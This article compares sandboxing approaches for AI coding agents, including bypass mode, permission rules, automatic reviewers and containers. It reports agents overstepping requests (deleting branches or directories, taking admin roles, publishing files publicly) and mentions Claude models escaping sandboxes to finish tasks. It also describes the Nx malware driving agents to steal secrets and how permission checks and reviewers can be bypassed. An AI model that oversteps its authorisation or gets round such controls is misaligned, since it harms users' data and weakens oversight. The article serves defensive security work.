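# Sandboxing AI agents: no sandbox, built-in tool controls and general-purpose containers compared

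## What an AI agent can reach on a computer

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. It requests a file and gets the contents, or requests a command and gets the output, until it has an answer. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can read and edit the files of a software project and run commands on the programmer's own computer. Sandboxing means running a program with limits on what it can access, so that a mistake or an attack can do damage only within those limits.

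An AI agent running with no restrictions can do roughly everything its user can do. Some people run agents this way, some rely on the controls that come with the agent tool, and some put the entire agent inside a container or a virtual machine.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer opens a terminal in a project directory, starts an agent and types "fix the failing test". A test is a small program that checks whether other code behaves as it should. The agent consists of a model and a program around it called the harness. The model usually runs on an AI company's servers, and it only takes in text and produces text. The harness runs on the programmer's machine in this example. It offers the model tools, runs the model's tool calls and returns the results.

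In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin describes the cycle for Codex. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to run a command in a given directory with a time limit. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the full prompt back. This repeats until the model replies without calling a tool. Bolin notes that a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

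Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a likely sequence for fixing the failing test: run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The model chooses each step based on the result of the previous one.

In the opening step, the model writes only a line of text. The harness passes that line to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and the shell starts the test runner as a new process (a running program). The test runner loads the project's code and the outside libraries it depends on. Some tests start further processes, such as a small web server or a database. Together these form a process tree, in which each process has a parent that started it.

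On ordinary desktop systems, a child process normally starts with the same user identity as its parent, and the operating system decides what a process may open largely based on that identity. The harness and the shell therefore run as the programmer, and so does code from a library deep in the dependency tree that neither the programmer nor the model has looked at.

Anthropic says that Claude Code can run any command the user could run. It can therefore reach far more than it needs to repair one test, including the whole project, other projects on the same disk, the key files the programmer uses to log in to servers, and whatever the machine can reach over the network.

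Little of this access is specific to AI. The test suites that programmers routinely start by hand have the same access. With an agent, though, a model chooses the commands, and many may run between human checks.

### The parts of a session that can act

Shell commands are the widest channel, but a session has several others.

File-editing tools don't use the shell. The harness opens and rewrites the file directly, with the permissions it has as a process run by the user. It can keep a copy of the old contents, as Claude Code does, so that the user can return to an earlier state. These copies cover only file changes, so they can't undo a change to a remote database.

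MCP servers are programs that give an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for connecting agents to outside services. One server might search a company's bug tracker, and another might query a database. A local MCP server runs as a process on the user's machine. A remote one runs on someone else's machine, and its behaviour can change at any time after the user has approved it, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out.

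Hooks are scripts that the harness runs automatically at set points in a session, without the model having to call them. The survey *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists tool calls, file writes and the start of a subagent as typical points. Hooks are defined in configuration files, some of which are in the project directory, so a hook may come from whoever wrote the project rather than from the person running the agent.

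Subagents are further runs of the same loop, which the main agent starts to hand off part of a job. In Claude Code, a subagent normally starts without the earlier conversation and returns only a summary, so its individual tool calls never appear in the main thread. Checking what the user authorised is harder inside a subagent, because the main agent's instruction appears where a user's request would, and everything in it looks approved.

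A limit on one of these parts does not necessarily restrict the others. For example, Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool Codex provides, and that MCP servers have to supply their own guardrails.

Zhou and colleagues argue that a practical agent is better understood as a model inside a harness than as a model with some accessories. This view seems right for questions of safety, because a model can delete something only by producing text that leads a harness to delete it. A control on the agent's actions therefore has to work on the harness, or on the processes around and beneath it.

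### Whether an action may run, and what it can touch

Permission and isolation restrain an agent at different moments. Before an action runs, a person or a program can decide whether to permit it. While the action runs, the operating system or some outer layer can isolate it by limiting what it can touch. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its Claude Code documentation, where permission modes determine whether a tool call runs and whether the user sees a prompt first, and isolation restricts what a command can access once it is running.

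In the failing-test example, suppose the programmer is tired of approving the test command and tells the agent tool always to allow it. Each time the agent runs the tests, the harness allows the command because its text matches the rule. But what the command does depends on the files it loads, and the agent has been editing those files, so the same text can have a different effect. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code makes its permission decision from the command string, with a second model's judgement added in one mode. The operating system, by contrast, enforces the sandbox on the running process, so the boundary holds even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests.

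Isolation does not protect files that a process is allowed to change. If a process may write to the project directory, it may also delete a week of unsaved work there, and the operating system will allow this because it has no information about what the user wanted. A permission check can at least in principle use that information, since a person or a reviewing model can compare the action with the request.

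Users often rely on a sandbox instead of approving each command. Claude Code, for example, has a setting that runs sandboxed shell commands without asking for approval, on the reasoning that the sandbox already contains them.

### Four causes of harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous.

The agent may be overeager, meaning that it understands the goal and tries to help but does more than the user would approve. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a parallel line of work in a project's version history). The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the local copies.

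An agent may make an honest mistake, by which Anthropic means misjudging how far the effects of an action will spread. For example, it might empty a database that colleagues are using because it thinks the database is a scratch copy for testing.

An AI agent may follow a prompt injection, which is an instruction planted in material the agent reads to divert it from the user's task. For example, an agent fixing a test might open a library's help page containing an instruction to send the project's settings to a stranger.

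The model may also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own. A hypothetical example is an agent that fixes the test as asked but also switches off the log of its own actions, for reasons unrelated to the test. Anthropic wrote in the first half of 2026 that it did not currently see such misalignment in practice, though it evaluates every model for it. This judgement covers only the company's own models at that time.

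Overeager help and honest mistakes are hard to tell apart, and another case from the log could count as either. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to someone else.

A bigger gap is that none of the four causes covers the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) sorts the risks differently, into misbehaviour by the model, attacks from outside, and misuse by the user, who may direct the agent to do harm out of malice or carelessness.

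Anthropic's position is that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. This is clearly right for a hard boundary, because a process that cannot reach the shared database cannot empty it, whatever led the agent to try. The cause matters more for softer controls, because a warning that would stop an honest mistake may do nothing against an agent that is following an attacker's instructions. Even an agent that is only trying to help may not stop at a barrier. Anthropic reports having seen Claude models get out of a sandbox to complete a task.

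### Kernel, container, virtual machine

The kernel is the core program of an operating system. It manages the disk, memory and network hardware, and other programs have to go through it to open a file, start a process or send data. This makes it a good place to set limits, because even if a model disregards an instruction in its prompt, a process cannot read a file that the kernel blocks it from opening. The sandboxes built into agent tools rely on the kernel to enforce their restrictions.

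A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, users and network, so it looks like a small separate computer from the inside. They run as ordinary processes on the host (the user's actual machine) and share its kernel with everything else running there. A serious flaw in the kernel could therefore let a process escape the container.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor gives it a share of the real hardware and keeps it separate from the host. Anthropic used this design for the first version of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, giving the virtual machine its own Linux kernel, filesystem and process table. An intruder who took over that kernel would still have to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly.

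A coding agent in a container or virtual machine needs access to the code it works on. Users usually provide this by mounting a host directory, which makes the directory visible inside the container or virtual machine. If the mount is writable, any change the agent makes to the files also appears on the host, because there is only one copy.

### Two yardsticks from 1975

The problem of giving a program enough access but not too much is far older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) deals with computers used at once by many people who should not all have the same authority. Its first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, lists eight design principles, two of which are useful for judging agents.

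Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of rights that the job requires. The main reason Saltzer and Schroeder give is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. An agent with all the user's rights has far more than it needs to fix one failing test. But least privilege assumes that somebody can say beforehand what the job requires, which is difficult with an agent because it works out its steps as it goes. For example, the fix may turn out to need a new library from the internet. Anthropic also argues that a coding agent without access to files, shell and network would have limited usefulness, so the smallest workable set of rights may not be very small.

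Complete mediation is Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". This includes access during start-up, recovery and maintenance, so in an agent session the rule covers hooks and MCP servers as well as shell commands. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, and a permission rule that always allows the test command does something very similar.

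They also noted that many systems of their day had features that caught users' mistakes but could not stop a determined user. They wrote that such features may make it likely that any breach is deliberate, but that it would be wrong to claim these systems provide security. Some controls on agents likewise help against overeagerness and honest mistakes but are much weaker against an attacker.

### The three approaches

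With no sandbox, the agent runs directly on the host with the user's rights. In the least restricted version of this setup, the user also turns on a bypass mode, which lets the agent act without approval prompts.

Built-in tool controls come with the agent tool itself. Permission modes determine which actions run without asking, which need approval and which the harness blocks. In one mode, an automatic reviewer can approve or block actions in place of the user. This reviewer is a model, and current versions of Claude Code start terminal sessions in this mode. A separate built-in sandbox uses operating-system limits to restrict the file and network access of commands the tool runs.

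A general isolated environment is a container or virtual machine that holds the whole agent, including its harness, and works with any agent tool. It can run on the user's computer or a cloud company's. Whoever sets it up chooses what to mount, which credentials to put inside and what outbound network traffic (egress) to allow. It can be combined with the built-in controls. For example, Anthropic describes running Claude Code's own sandbox inside a container as a second layer.

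## Running an agent with no sandbox

An agent with no sandbox can still ask the user to approve commands before running them, but approval does not limit what a command can access once it starts.

### What each setting removes

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness pauses for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. If the user approves a command and has not turned on the separate built-in sandbox, the command runs limited only by the user's own permissions.

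Bypass mode removes these prompts. According to Anthropic, it also removes the safety checks on writes to otherwise protected paths, such as shell start-up files and `.git`, the directory where the version-control program Git keeps a project's history. Users have to turn the mode on themselves, because Claude Code ignores any request to enable it from a project's settings files, which a stranger may have written.

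In bypass mode, rules that block particular tools or commands still apply, as do rules that require Claude Code to ask first. Claude Code also asks before running a delete command on a critical path, such as the home directory or the root of the disk, and in a terminal it refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. But this check covers only `rm` and `rmdir`. Anthropic warns that it can miss some of those commands, and other programs can delete the same directories. Recent versions also have a setting that turns this prompt off. Anthropic advises using bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines without internet access, and says the mode offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions.

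OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex has one setting for what commands can technically do and another for when the agent must ask for approval. A user can therefore set approvals to "never" and keep the sandbox, so the agent works without interruption inside its limits. Full access removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts, and OpenAI marks it "not recommended". It also switches web search from a stored index to live pages, which exposes the agent to more text that an attacker could have planted. Codex's newer permission profiles, described in OpenAI's *Permissions*, include an equivalent called `:danger-full-access`, which removes the local sandbox restrictions. Users cannot build a custom profile on top of it.

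| Setting | When the agent asks | Operating-system limits on commands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode, sandbox off | Before most edits, shell commands and network use | Only the user's own rights |
| Claude Code, bypass mode | Almost never | Only the user's own rights, unless the user turns on the separate sandbox |
| Codex, default for projects under version control | Before editing outside the workspace or using the network | Writes only in the workspace, no network |
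| Codex, approvals set to "never" | Never | Whichever sandbox the user chose |
| Codex, full access without approvals | Never | Only the user's own rights |

### How many people work this way

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

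The 62% is hard to interpret, because permanently approving one test command is a much smaller step than approving everything. Neither figure separates sessions on the host from sessions inside a container, where Anthropic recommends using bypass mode. So at most a quarter of sessions began in bypass mode with no sandbox, and probably fewer. But the figures leave out everyone who keeps the prompts but has no isolation. They also predate 14 August 2026, when Anthropic began making its automatic reviewer the default on most plans. That change may have led some people to stop using bypass mode.

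About a quarter of sessions use bypass mode, usually nicknamed "YOLO mode" (from "you only live once"). That is a lot for a setting with "dangerously" in its name, but *Sandboxing for YOLO Safety*, a September 2026 blog post, overstates its use by calling it the new norm.

### The case for it

*Claude Code is my computer*, a mid-2025 blog post by the developer steipete, gives the most enthusiastic account of bypass mode on a real machine. He pointed the agent at a backup disk and had it set up a new Mac, including system preferences and command-line tools, in under an hour. Another time, it created private keys, added them to the keychain (the Mac's store of passwords and keys), built an application and uploaded it. He estimated that the agent saved him an hour a day, and he reported no incidents in two months.

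Jobs like these need the host. An agent in a container could write a script to change the Mac's settings, but couldn't apply it from there. Ordinary programming is also easier on the host, which already has the right compilers, the test database and the programmer's logins. The user also has no sandbox to set up. *Sandboxing for YOLO Safety* describes writing good permission rules as tedious, especially when an agent works in several copies of a repository and strings commands together to move between them.

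Another reason people turn off permission prompts is that the prompts interrupt their work. *I'm waiting for Claude to rm rf my computer* describes switching to bypass mode, which skips the prompts, after too many sessions of pressing Enter every 30 seconds to let the agent read a file. Willison (2025), in *Living dangerously with Claude*, calls bypass mode "a completely different product" from the default. He asked an agent to get a newly released text-recognition model running on awkward hardware, and it succeeded in 40 minutes with three further prompts, while he had breakfast. *Agentic coding techniques* describes giving an agent a well-specified issue and finding a pull request (a proposed set of changes) ready for review 45 minutes later. By Anthropic's count, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so it is unclear how much protection they lose by turning them off.

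But this is an argument for removing prompts, and the people who make it often keep a sandbox. Willison's agent was working inside a fresh container on a separate device, and he ended his talk by telling the audience to live dangerously in a sandbox. *Agentic coding techniques* says that nobody should run agents this way directly on their own computer. *YOLO Mode Is the Right Default*, from Pulumi, which sells infrastructure software, supports running without prompts but calls the laptop the wrong place to do it. The remaining arguments for using the bare host are that the agent works in the real environment and that no set-up is needed.

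Another argument for running without a sandbox is that models have improved. *Dangerously Skip Permissions* describes how its author stopped writing code when Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, stopped reviewing it with Opus 4.5 in November, and turned on bypass mode after Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *Sandboxing for YOLO Safety* reports that the tools of summer 2026 seem very good at keeping agents away from files outside the repository. However, models still differ widely in their resistance to prompt injection, even in tests run without an automatic reviewer.

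A user's own good experience is weak evidence about rare disasters. If an agent destroys something important once every three years on average, a user has about a 95% chance of seeing no such incident in a given two months. Even if the average were once every twenty days, about one user in twenty would see none in two months. Pulumi acknowledges that an incident is unlikely on any given day, but warns against concluding that one will never happen.

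Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how often coding agents cause damage. Zhong, Liao and colleagues write in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that these agents "regularly corrupt data, delete files, and leak secrets", but "regularly" could describe a wide range of rates.

Users of bypass mode also rely on being able to undo damage. Illinois Tech's guide *Claude Code* calls version control "your safety net" and advises committing early and often, which means saving frequent snapshots of the project. This works well for undoing a bad edit to a source file, but two incidents in 2025 involved other kinds of loss.

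### The deleted home directory

On 8 December 2025, a Reddit user posted that Claude Code had wiped their Mac. According to a copy of the post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, they had asked the agent to clean up packages in an old repository. The agent ran a command to delete three items in the project and then the user's entire home directory.

The evidence is thin. The explanation comes from Claude, which the user had asked to look at the log. Willison (2025) quoted that explanation the next day. Claude's list of what was gone, including the desktop, documents and keychain, matches what such a command would delete. Some commenters on the forum Hacker News did not believe the story when tamnd posted *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac* there. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) treats it as fact and adds that recovery was impossible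 because the drive had already cleared the freed space. Docker sells sandboxes for agents, and its account doesn't mention which permission mode was on.

The mistake is still plausible, and Docker describes a similar case that is better documented. In October 2025, the developer Mike Wolak filed a bug report after Claude Code ran a delete command starting from the root of his Linux system. The log contained thousands of "permission denied" messages where the operating system had protected its own directories, but every file that Wolak owned was gone. He was not running Claude Code in bypass mode. According to Docker, the permission system failed to recognise what the command would do before it was approved.

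Claude Code's current check on critical paths targets this kind of command and would probably have caught the December one, even in bypass mode. But a different program that deletes files, or a form of the command that the check doesn't recognise, could still do the same damage.

Version control could have restored only part of the December loss. Git normally keeps a project's history inside the project directory, so deleting the home directory also deletes the history of any project stored there. A copy on a server would restore whatever the user had committed and pushed, but not the documents, the keychain or that morning's uncommitted work. A full backup on a separate disk could have restored nearly everything up to the last snapshot.

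### The Nx compromise

Nx is a tool for building software projects, and programmers download it about four million times a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of it on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The security company StepSecurity counted eight of them over roughly five hours and twenty minutes. When someone installed one, it searched the machine for access tokens, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and uploaded what it found to a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account.

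The malicious code also checked whether Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI or Amazon Q was installed on the machine. If it found one, it started the agent with approvals switched off and prompted it to search for sensitive files. Even a programmer who had never used bypass mode could therefore have had an agent running in it, because the attackers chose the settings.

The agents did not reliably help the attack. *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), a personal blog post, reports, citing the security company Wiz, that about half the affected machines had at least one such tool, but that theft through the agent worked less than a quarter of the time. The post attributes the low success rate to models refusing suspicious requests. These second-hand figures give some support to the view that a model's own behaviour offers protection. The protection was only partial, because the malicious code could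 also steal tokens without an agent's help.

Whether a sandbox around the agent would have helped depends on who installed the package. Docker writes that in many cases an agent installed it during a routine task. The malicious code would then have found little if the agent had been in an isolated environment with no credentials. But The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reports that the code often ran through the Nx extension for a code editor. In that case it ran directly on the host, and a container that held only the agent would not have stopped it. This makes Nx weaker evidence against unsandboxed agents than people sometimes suggest. Much of the problem was that any of the user's programs could read valuable secrets.

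Backups and version control were almost useless here because the attack copied files and left the originals in place. A backup could help someone rebuild a clean machine, but it couldn't undo the leak, which The Hacker News reports exposed 2,349 distinct secrets, mostly keys and tokens for GitHub.

The owner of a leaked secret can only revoke it and issue a new one, preferably before someone uses it. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) reports that on 28 August, two days after the theft, the attackers used stolen tokens that still worked to make victims' private repositories public. Making a repository private again does not remove the copies that other people have made.

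### Separate accounts, spare machines and backups

People who want more protection than the bare host gives, but don't want to maintain a container, can run the agent under a separate user account. Alpert (2025), in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, points out that desktop operating systems were not really designed to put strong security boundaries between things running on one machine. They do have a fairly good boundary between users.

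*Dangerously Skip Permissions* describes its author's setup, in which the agent has its own user account without administrator rights and can change files only in its own directories and in shared ones. The agent also has its own server keys, its own GitHub token and a browser with none of the author's logins. Most of these credentials are read-only. The author calls this "far less than perfect isolation" but thinks it is plenty to stop a "bumbling intern" from destroying anything important. SandVault sets up something similar on a Mac, and McQuaid (2026) recommends it partly because it doesn't need Docker.

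A separate account would have contained the December deletion, because the home directory in the command would have been the agent's own. It would also have reduced the harm from a malicious package the agent installed, though the package could still steal private code with a read-only token. The account does not restrict network access, and the agent can read any file that the system leaves open to other users. It is also less convenient than running the agent under the user's own account, since the user has to set up separate tools and logins.

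On a spare machine, the agent doesn't share a disk or a kernel with the user's main computer. A bad delete command can't reach the personal files and saved passwords on the main computer unless the two machines share a drive. The protection weakens if the user signs in to all the same accounts on the spare, as people tend to do when something won't work without a login. Willison prefers a cloud service, because then the worst outcome for the machine is that an attacker takes over the provider's computer, though he adds that source code can still leak from it. Elsewhere he lists the risk that an attacker uses the agent's machine to attack other targets, which a spare computer with an open internet connection doesn't prevent.

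Backups protect against deletion and corruption, and they are the only measure here that doesn't change the agent's working environment. *Claude Code is my computer* describes a setup with hourly snapshots and a separate clone of the disk, so a bad command should lose at most about an hour's work. Version control has more gaps, because it doesn't save uncommitted changes and developers usually configure it to ignore some files, such as local settings that contain passwords. For example, if an agent copies a database into the project directory, deletes the original, and later runs a clean-up that removes every file Git isn't tracking, the copy is deleted too and Git can't restore it.

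The agent also shouldn't be able to reach the backup. Bypass mode and full access both allow writes to `.git`, so a project's local history is not safe from the agent. A backup drive that stays plugged in and writable is simply another directory.

Restoring a few files before an accident shows whether the backup works. According to Docker, the investor Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork in early 2026 to tidy his wife's desktop and lost a folder with 15 years of family photos. He got them back only because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days. Cowork's first version ran in a virtual machine, so users still need backups of whatever a sandboxed agent may change. A backup of the user's computer cannot repair damage elsewhere, for example if the agent uses a valid password to delete a company's live database.

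## Built-in permission prompts, rules and automatic reviewers

The permission system in an agent tool acts before a tool call runs, whereas backups and separate accounts limit the damage from an action that has already run. The harness runs each call, refuses it, or passes the decision to the user or a second model.

### From tool call to decision

Suppose the agent from the failing-test example is in Claude Code's Manual mode, and the model requests `npm test`, a common command for running a JavaScript project's tests. The harness checks the command against the permission rules in its settings files before passing it to the shell. Anthropic describes three kinds of rule: a deny rule blocks a matching call, an ask rule forces a prompt, and an allow rule lets the call run without one.

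The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific. For example, if a user denies all `aws` commands, which control Amazon's cloud service, but allows the one that lists stored files, Claude Code still blocks that command.

A single line can chain several shell commands. Claude Code splits the line into its parts, runs it without a prompt only if every part qualifies, and blocks it if any part is denied. Claude Code also has a fixed list of read-only commands, such as those that list a directory, which it normally runs without asking. If it can't fully parse a command, it asks.

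If no rule covers an action, the permission mode determines what happens. In Manual mode, the user sees a prompt with the command and a short description. They can approve it once, approve it and skip future prompts for similar commands, or refuse. Some prompts also offer a switch to auto mode. A user who refuses can type a reason, which the harness passes to the model. If the user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves an allow rule for future sessions anywhere in that repository, so an approval given during a small fix can still apply months later.

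The order is slightly different for programs that embed Claude Code, where, according to Anthropic, the harness applies the mode before it checks the allow rules.

The harness enforces these rules whatever the model tries to do. Instructions in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing guidance that Claude Code gives the model, influence what the model tries but don't change what the harness permits. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used an automatic classifier to estimate that the built-in controls could cover 16.6% of the security instructions in these files. Even that figure is too high compared with human labels, according to the paper. The controls can't cover "never commit secrets", for example, because no permission pattern inspects the content of a file.

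Rules can match the text of a command. A deny rule of this kind blocks the form the agent usually writes, but it may miss other ways of starting the same program. Anthropic says such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

### Similar names with different meanings

*Codex CLI Smart Approvals* (2026) lists three outcomes for Codex's command rules (allow, prompt and forbidden), and the strictest one applies when several rules match. This is close to Claude Code's system, but an allow rule in Codex can lift the operating-system limits on a command as well as the prompt. Codex normally runs commands inside its built-in sandbox, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the rules govern which commands may run outside it.

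The modes differ more than the rules do.

| Setting | What happens to an action that no rule settles |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | The user decides, except for most read-only actions |
| Claude Code, `acceptEdits` | File edits and common file commands run inside the working directory; the user decides on most other actions |
| Claude Code, plan | The agent explores and proposes a plan, and normally can't edit source files until the user approves it |
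| Claude Code, auto | A second model reviews most shell commands, network use and changes outside the project |
| Claude Code, `dontAsk` | The harness refuses anything that would need a prompt |
| Claude Code, bypass | Almost everything runs |
| Codex, `on-request` | Commands run inside the sandbox, and Codex asks before going beyond it |
| Codex, `never` | Codex never asks, and the chosen sandbox sets the limits |
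| Codex, `untrusted` (retired) | Codex asked before running commands outside a trusted set |

"Don't ask" can be confusing because it has opposite effects in Claude Code. Clicking "don't ask again" on a prompt allows similar commands in future, but `dontAsk` mode refuses every call that would have needed a prompt. Anthropic intends that mode for automated jobs where nobody is there to answer. Codex's `never` setting only turns off approval prompts and leaves the sandbox to limit what the agent can do.

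Other mode and flag names can also mislead. In Claude Code's settings files, `default` means Manual mode, although Anthropic has since made auto mode the usual starting point for terminal sessions. `acceptEdits` approves commands that delete files in the working directory as well as changes to text. Codex's newer `--approve-for-me` flag sends approval requests to an automatic reviewer rather than approving them all, according to *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026).

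Older guides to Codex still recommend the `untrusted` policy, which asked about commands even when the sandbox already restricted them. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) dates the policy's removal to version 0.149.0, released on 20 August 2026. *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* lists the remaining options as `on-request`, `never` and a granular form with separate settings for different kinds of prompt. It also notes that users can still mark a project as untrusted, in which case Codex asks before every command unless a rule allows it.

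### What a permission check can take into account

Programmers use the command `git push` to upload their changes to a shared copy of a project. A force push does the same but can overwrite the shared copy's history, including other people's work. A sandbox that only restricts files and network destinations can't distinguish the two, because both use the same program to connect to the same server. The harness has the full command and the user's request, so a check there can allow a routine push and block a destructive one.

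In Claude Code's auto mode, the automatic reviewer by default allows ordinary pushes to the repository the user is working in and blocks force pushes. The user can clear the block, but has to name both the action and the branch, so "you can force-push" isn't enough. Before running a command that would discard any uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and gives the reviewer the result.

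Users can also set limits in ordinary language. If someone writes "don't push", the reviewer treats it as a reason to block pushes that it would otherwise allow. But the reviewer gets these limits from the conversation each time it checks an action, so a limit can disappear when the harness shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must always apply.

Anthropic gives three examples of actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In the first, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A container could not have prevented this if the agent's credentials allowed both roles. In the second, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the third, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly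 two thousand pods (small groups of containers) on a shared cluster. Anthropic picked these cases itself, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the reviewer decides correctly, but they do show mismatches between request and action that a reviewer can detect only if it has access to the request.

Least privilege is hard to apply to agents because nobody can list beforehand everything an agent will need. Permission checks partly address this because they can grant access one step at a time, as the need appears.

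### Approval fatigue

All of this depends on somebody considering each prompt. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026. But they reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they don't simply approve everything they see.

Users could approve 97% of prompts and still be reading them, because most prompts are for harmless commands that an attentive user would approve. OpenAI's automatic reviewer also approves about 99% of the requests it gets, and its rate can't be due to boredom. The approval rate matters less than whether the few refusals are of dangerous commands.

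The rules that people write are more worrying. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a shell allow-rule by hand, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python or Node. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so such a rule permits nearly anything. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are shares of all active users, in which case almost everyone who writes a rule writes a dangerously broad one, or only of those who wrote a rule, in which case about a quarter of all active users have a rule that broad.

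OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had set Codex to always allow a command that starts another copy of Codex with approvals and the sandbox turned off. Trębacz and colleagues argue that too many prompts create risk, because frustrated users write rules like these or switch to full access.

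### How the automatic reviewers work

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both replace the user with a model that approves or blocks actions, but they review different things.

In auto mode, the user's rules still apply first. Claude Code sets aside the broadest allow rules, such as those for whole interpreters, because they would let commands skip the reviewer. Most read-only actions and edits inside the project then go ahead without review. Nearly everything else, including ordinary shell commands, goes to the reviewer.

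OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer with a narrower job. The main agent works inside the sandbox, and the reviewer considers only requests to go beyond it, plus some tool and browser actions that need approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. A person approving by hand would have been interrupted 720 times. Auto-review can't make up for a sandbox that is too loose, because it never receives the actions the sandbox already permits.

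The reviewers also get different information. Claude Code's receives the user's messages, the CLAUDE.md file and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removes tool results because an attacker's text would appear there. As a result, the reviewer sometimes can't check where a detail came from, such as whether the agent looked up the number of a job it is cancelling or invented it. When Anthropic tried including the missing material, the reviewer did worse on a set of overeager actions.

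Codex's reviewer does receive tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning, and can look things up itself. This gives it more information when a request is unclear, but also exposes it to planted instructions. Neither company has published a test that compares the two designs with everything else held equal.

Auto mode decides in up to two stages. A quick yes-or-no check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check with written reasoning reconsiders whatever the quick one flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The two together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but also let through more dangerous ones. A separate screening step scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads the results.

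When an automatic reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and can try something safer. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews.

### The test with 1,053 testers

To compare auto mode with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then checked how auto mode handled the same commands.

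The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
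| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or auto mode could veto a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of the ones it blocked. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

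Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop comes from comparing different people at different points in a session, and Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose those points at random. Still, the drop fits the idea that people stop reading after dozens of harmless prompts.

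The main weakness is that the testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have approved commands that they would refuse on their own machines. Knowing that they were being evaluated, however, might have made them more careful. Having less at stake is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if people caught four times as many dangerous commands on their own projects, they would stop about 54%, far short of 89%.

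The study also doesn't measure how often either side blocks a harmless command, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% rate from March suggests that auto mode is far from blocking everything, but it came from a different test and an earlier version.

The study also doesn't show that auto mode beats careful review, because it compares a model with people clicking through prompts. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it would still have let 11% of these commands through.

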